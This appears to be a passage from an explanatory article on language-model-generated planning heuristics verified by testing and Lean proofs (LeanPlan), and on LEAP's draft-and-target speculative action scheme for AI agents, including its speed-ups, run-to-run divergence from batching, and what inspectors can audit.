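Tuisov and colleagues translated the rules of each domain into Rust by hand. For the competition tasks, a separate program, VAL, checked each plan against the original formal description, so it could catch translation errors that produced an invalid plan. They also tested a version of Pac-Man that is very hard to express in the standard planning language. For that game, they checked each plan by carrying out its actions and testing for the goal. A mistake in the hand-written rules could therefore cause the same error in both the search and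 the check.

### Testing and proving the code

A program can look for misleading estimates automatically. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, tested whether hill climbing could ever get stuck. Their checker follows every path on which the estimate keeps falling. If it reaches a state with no lower-estimate successor, it stops and gives the language model that state, its estimate and the estimates of its successors. For the Blocksworld heuristic, this would be the state with A in the arm and the three estimates of 6. The model then writes a new heuristic. The method needed an average of 3.4 programs per domain instead of 25, and the final heuristics led hill climbing to the goal on virtually all the larger test tasks. However, the checker examined only training tasks, and it counted a heuristic as correct on a task if it found no fault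 within 30 seconds.

A proof can cover tasks that nobody has tested. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The model had to prove that the heuristic never overestimates the number of actions remaining. A standard search algorithm called A* then returns a shortest plan if it returns one at all. (The general result allows actions to have different costs, but every action in these tests cost 1.)

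The proof requires that the estimate be zero at the goal and that no single action lower it by more than 1. Any plan must bring the estimate down to zero, so the plan needs at least as many actions as the starting estimate. R1's Blocksworld heuristic fails the second condition because lifting D off the upside-down tower lowers its estimate from 20 to 13.

LeanPlan's heuristic for Miconic meets both conditions. It adds 2 for each waiting passenger, 1 for each passenger in the lift, and 1 for each floor, other than the current one, where the lift must stop. If two people are waiting on floor 3 to go to floor 5 and the lift is on floor 1, the estimate is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan also has six actions: go to floor 3, pick up each passenger, go to floor 5, and let each passenger out.

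A small, trusted part of Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the language model. A separate program rejects any submission that skips part of a proof or adds new axioms. LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans. On 270 tasks from three unpublished domains, which the model could not have seen in public training data, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51.

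The proof holds only under stated assumptions, such as at most one block resting directly on another. LeanPlan checks these before each search and doesn't use the heuristic if one fails. One of these checks exposed an error in the competition's files, where a tile was marked as clear although a robot was standing on it. The proofs don't cover dead ends or unsolvable tasks, so a plan may exist even if LeanPlan finds none. They also can't reveal a rule missing from the formal description. If the description of a real lift omits its weight limit, a plan with a correct proof could still overload the lift.

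### Proposals that need a matching action

*LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to speed up AI agents and does not try to explain its proposals. These agents are programs in which a language model repeatedly reasons, chooses an action such as a call to a software tool, and reads the result. In LEAP, a small model, the *draft*, predicts what a much larger model, the *target*, will do. The target makes the final decision.

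The system works in rounds. The draft model proposes up to a fixed number of actions, usually two or three, and the system runs any tool calls in a copy of the environment so that the draft model can see the results. The target model then chooses its own action at each of these steps, with all the requests running in parallel. To match, two actions must use the same tool with the same arguments. The system accepts the draft model's actions up to the first mismatch, where it uses the target model's action instead. If the first of two proposals matches and the second doesn't, the round yields two actions, the first chosen by both models and the second by the target model alone.

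Every action that takes effect is one that the target produced at that point in the task. In LEAP, a poor proposal only wastes time, because if the draft misses a good action that the target would have chosen, the target still writes it.

Xu and colleagues trained a draft with 0.6 billion parameters on the actions of two targets with about 31 and 32 billion. With the larger target, training raised agreement from between 2 and 25 per cent to between 64 and 75 per cent, depending on the benchmark. Across four benchmarks and both targets, agents finished their tasks 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast. When tool calls take almost no time, the gain is roughly

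speed-up = actions per round / (target's time + draft's time)

with both times per round, in units of one ordinary target step. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-support tasks, a typical round gave 1.88 actions, and the predicted times were 1.16 and 0.03, for a speed-up of 1.58. The measured figure was also 1.58. A more accurate draft can be slower overall. When the larger target, with its reasoning switched off, served as its own draft on two planning benchmarks, its proposals matched at least as often, but the speed-up was only 1.16 and 1.13.

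On the two benchmarks that use tools, LEAP solved more tasks than the target alone in eight of 16 comparisons, fewer in five and the same number in three. The difference never exceeded three tasks out of 40 or 60. The other two benchmarks recorded only whether a run ended normally.

### The same model, a different run

LEAP's guarantee applies to single actions, not whole runs. When a graphics processor handles several requests together, its rounding errors depend on which requests share the batch. A tiny rounding difference can change one word in a long chain of reasoning, which can change the chosen action and the rest of the run.

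The larger target made the same decisions every time it ran alone. With LEAP, it made those same decisions from start to finish on 95.5 and 82.8 per cent of tasks in the two planning benchmarks, but on only 34.2 and 1.3 per cent in the two with tools, where it reasoned for 10 seconds or more per step. On τ²-bench, which had the lowest figure, 37 of the 40 tasks still received the same score with LEAP as without it. When Xu and colleagues made the target handle one request at a time, complete matches rose from none to 8 of the first 20 τ²-bench tasks. Batching therefore explains some of the divergence, but they did not find what caused the rest.

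Running the target again later may produce a different action even if LEAP kept its guarantee, so an auditor should save the target's output when the target approves each action.

### What an inspector gains, and at what cost

With a heuristic written as code, an inspector can work out exactly why the search expanded one state before another, change a rule and run the search again. With LEAP, the inspector can confirm that the target produced an action and then ignore the draft when asking why. But the target's reasons are as hard to establish as before. Agreement between the two models isn't independent evidence that an action is good, because the draft learned to imitate the target. In one test on a tool benchmark, a draft trained on the benchmark's correct answers matched the target 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for one trained on the target's own actions. (The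 two drafts also learned from different situations, which may account for part of the gap.)

Code is cheap to run, but someone must first write a formal description of the task's possible states, legal actions and goal. All of Corrêa and colleagues' experiments cost about 7 dollars in model fees, and a heuristic can serve every task in its domain. LEAP doesn't need a formal description, but it still runs the large target model for every action, and on τ²-bench it generated 16 per cent more text than that model alone. Each kind of work also needs its own draft model, since one trained on TaskBench matched the target only 23.3 per cent of the time on OpenAGI. Slow tools reduce the speed-up, which fell to 1.20 on one benchmark and 1.02 on the other when five seconds were added to every tool call. All of the tools ran in local simulations, which are easy to copy, but an email or a bank transfer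 can't be tried out this way unless someone builds a realistic simulation of it.

Neither design transfers easily to open-ended reasoning. Nobody can list the legal steps of a historical argument and write a test for its goal, as a planning domain requires. LEAP's exact matching also fails there, because two models can word the same step differently. Even in the multi-turn tool benchmark, the draft predicts only that the target will reply to the user, not how it will word the reply. Accepting steps with the same meaning would require another trained model to judge them, and that model would make the kinds of mistakes that learned scorers make when they prune a search.

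A formal check can still verify the result of open-ended work. GPT-5.6 Sol could have reached its LeanPlan heuristics through bad reasoning or lucky guesses, because Lean checks only the finished proof. A checked proof is enough to trust that a heuristic never overestimates, since that property has an exact meaning in a planning domain.
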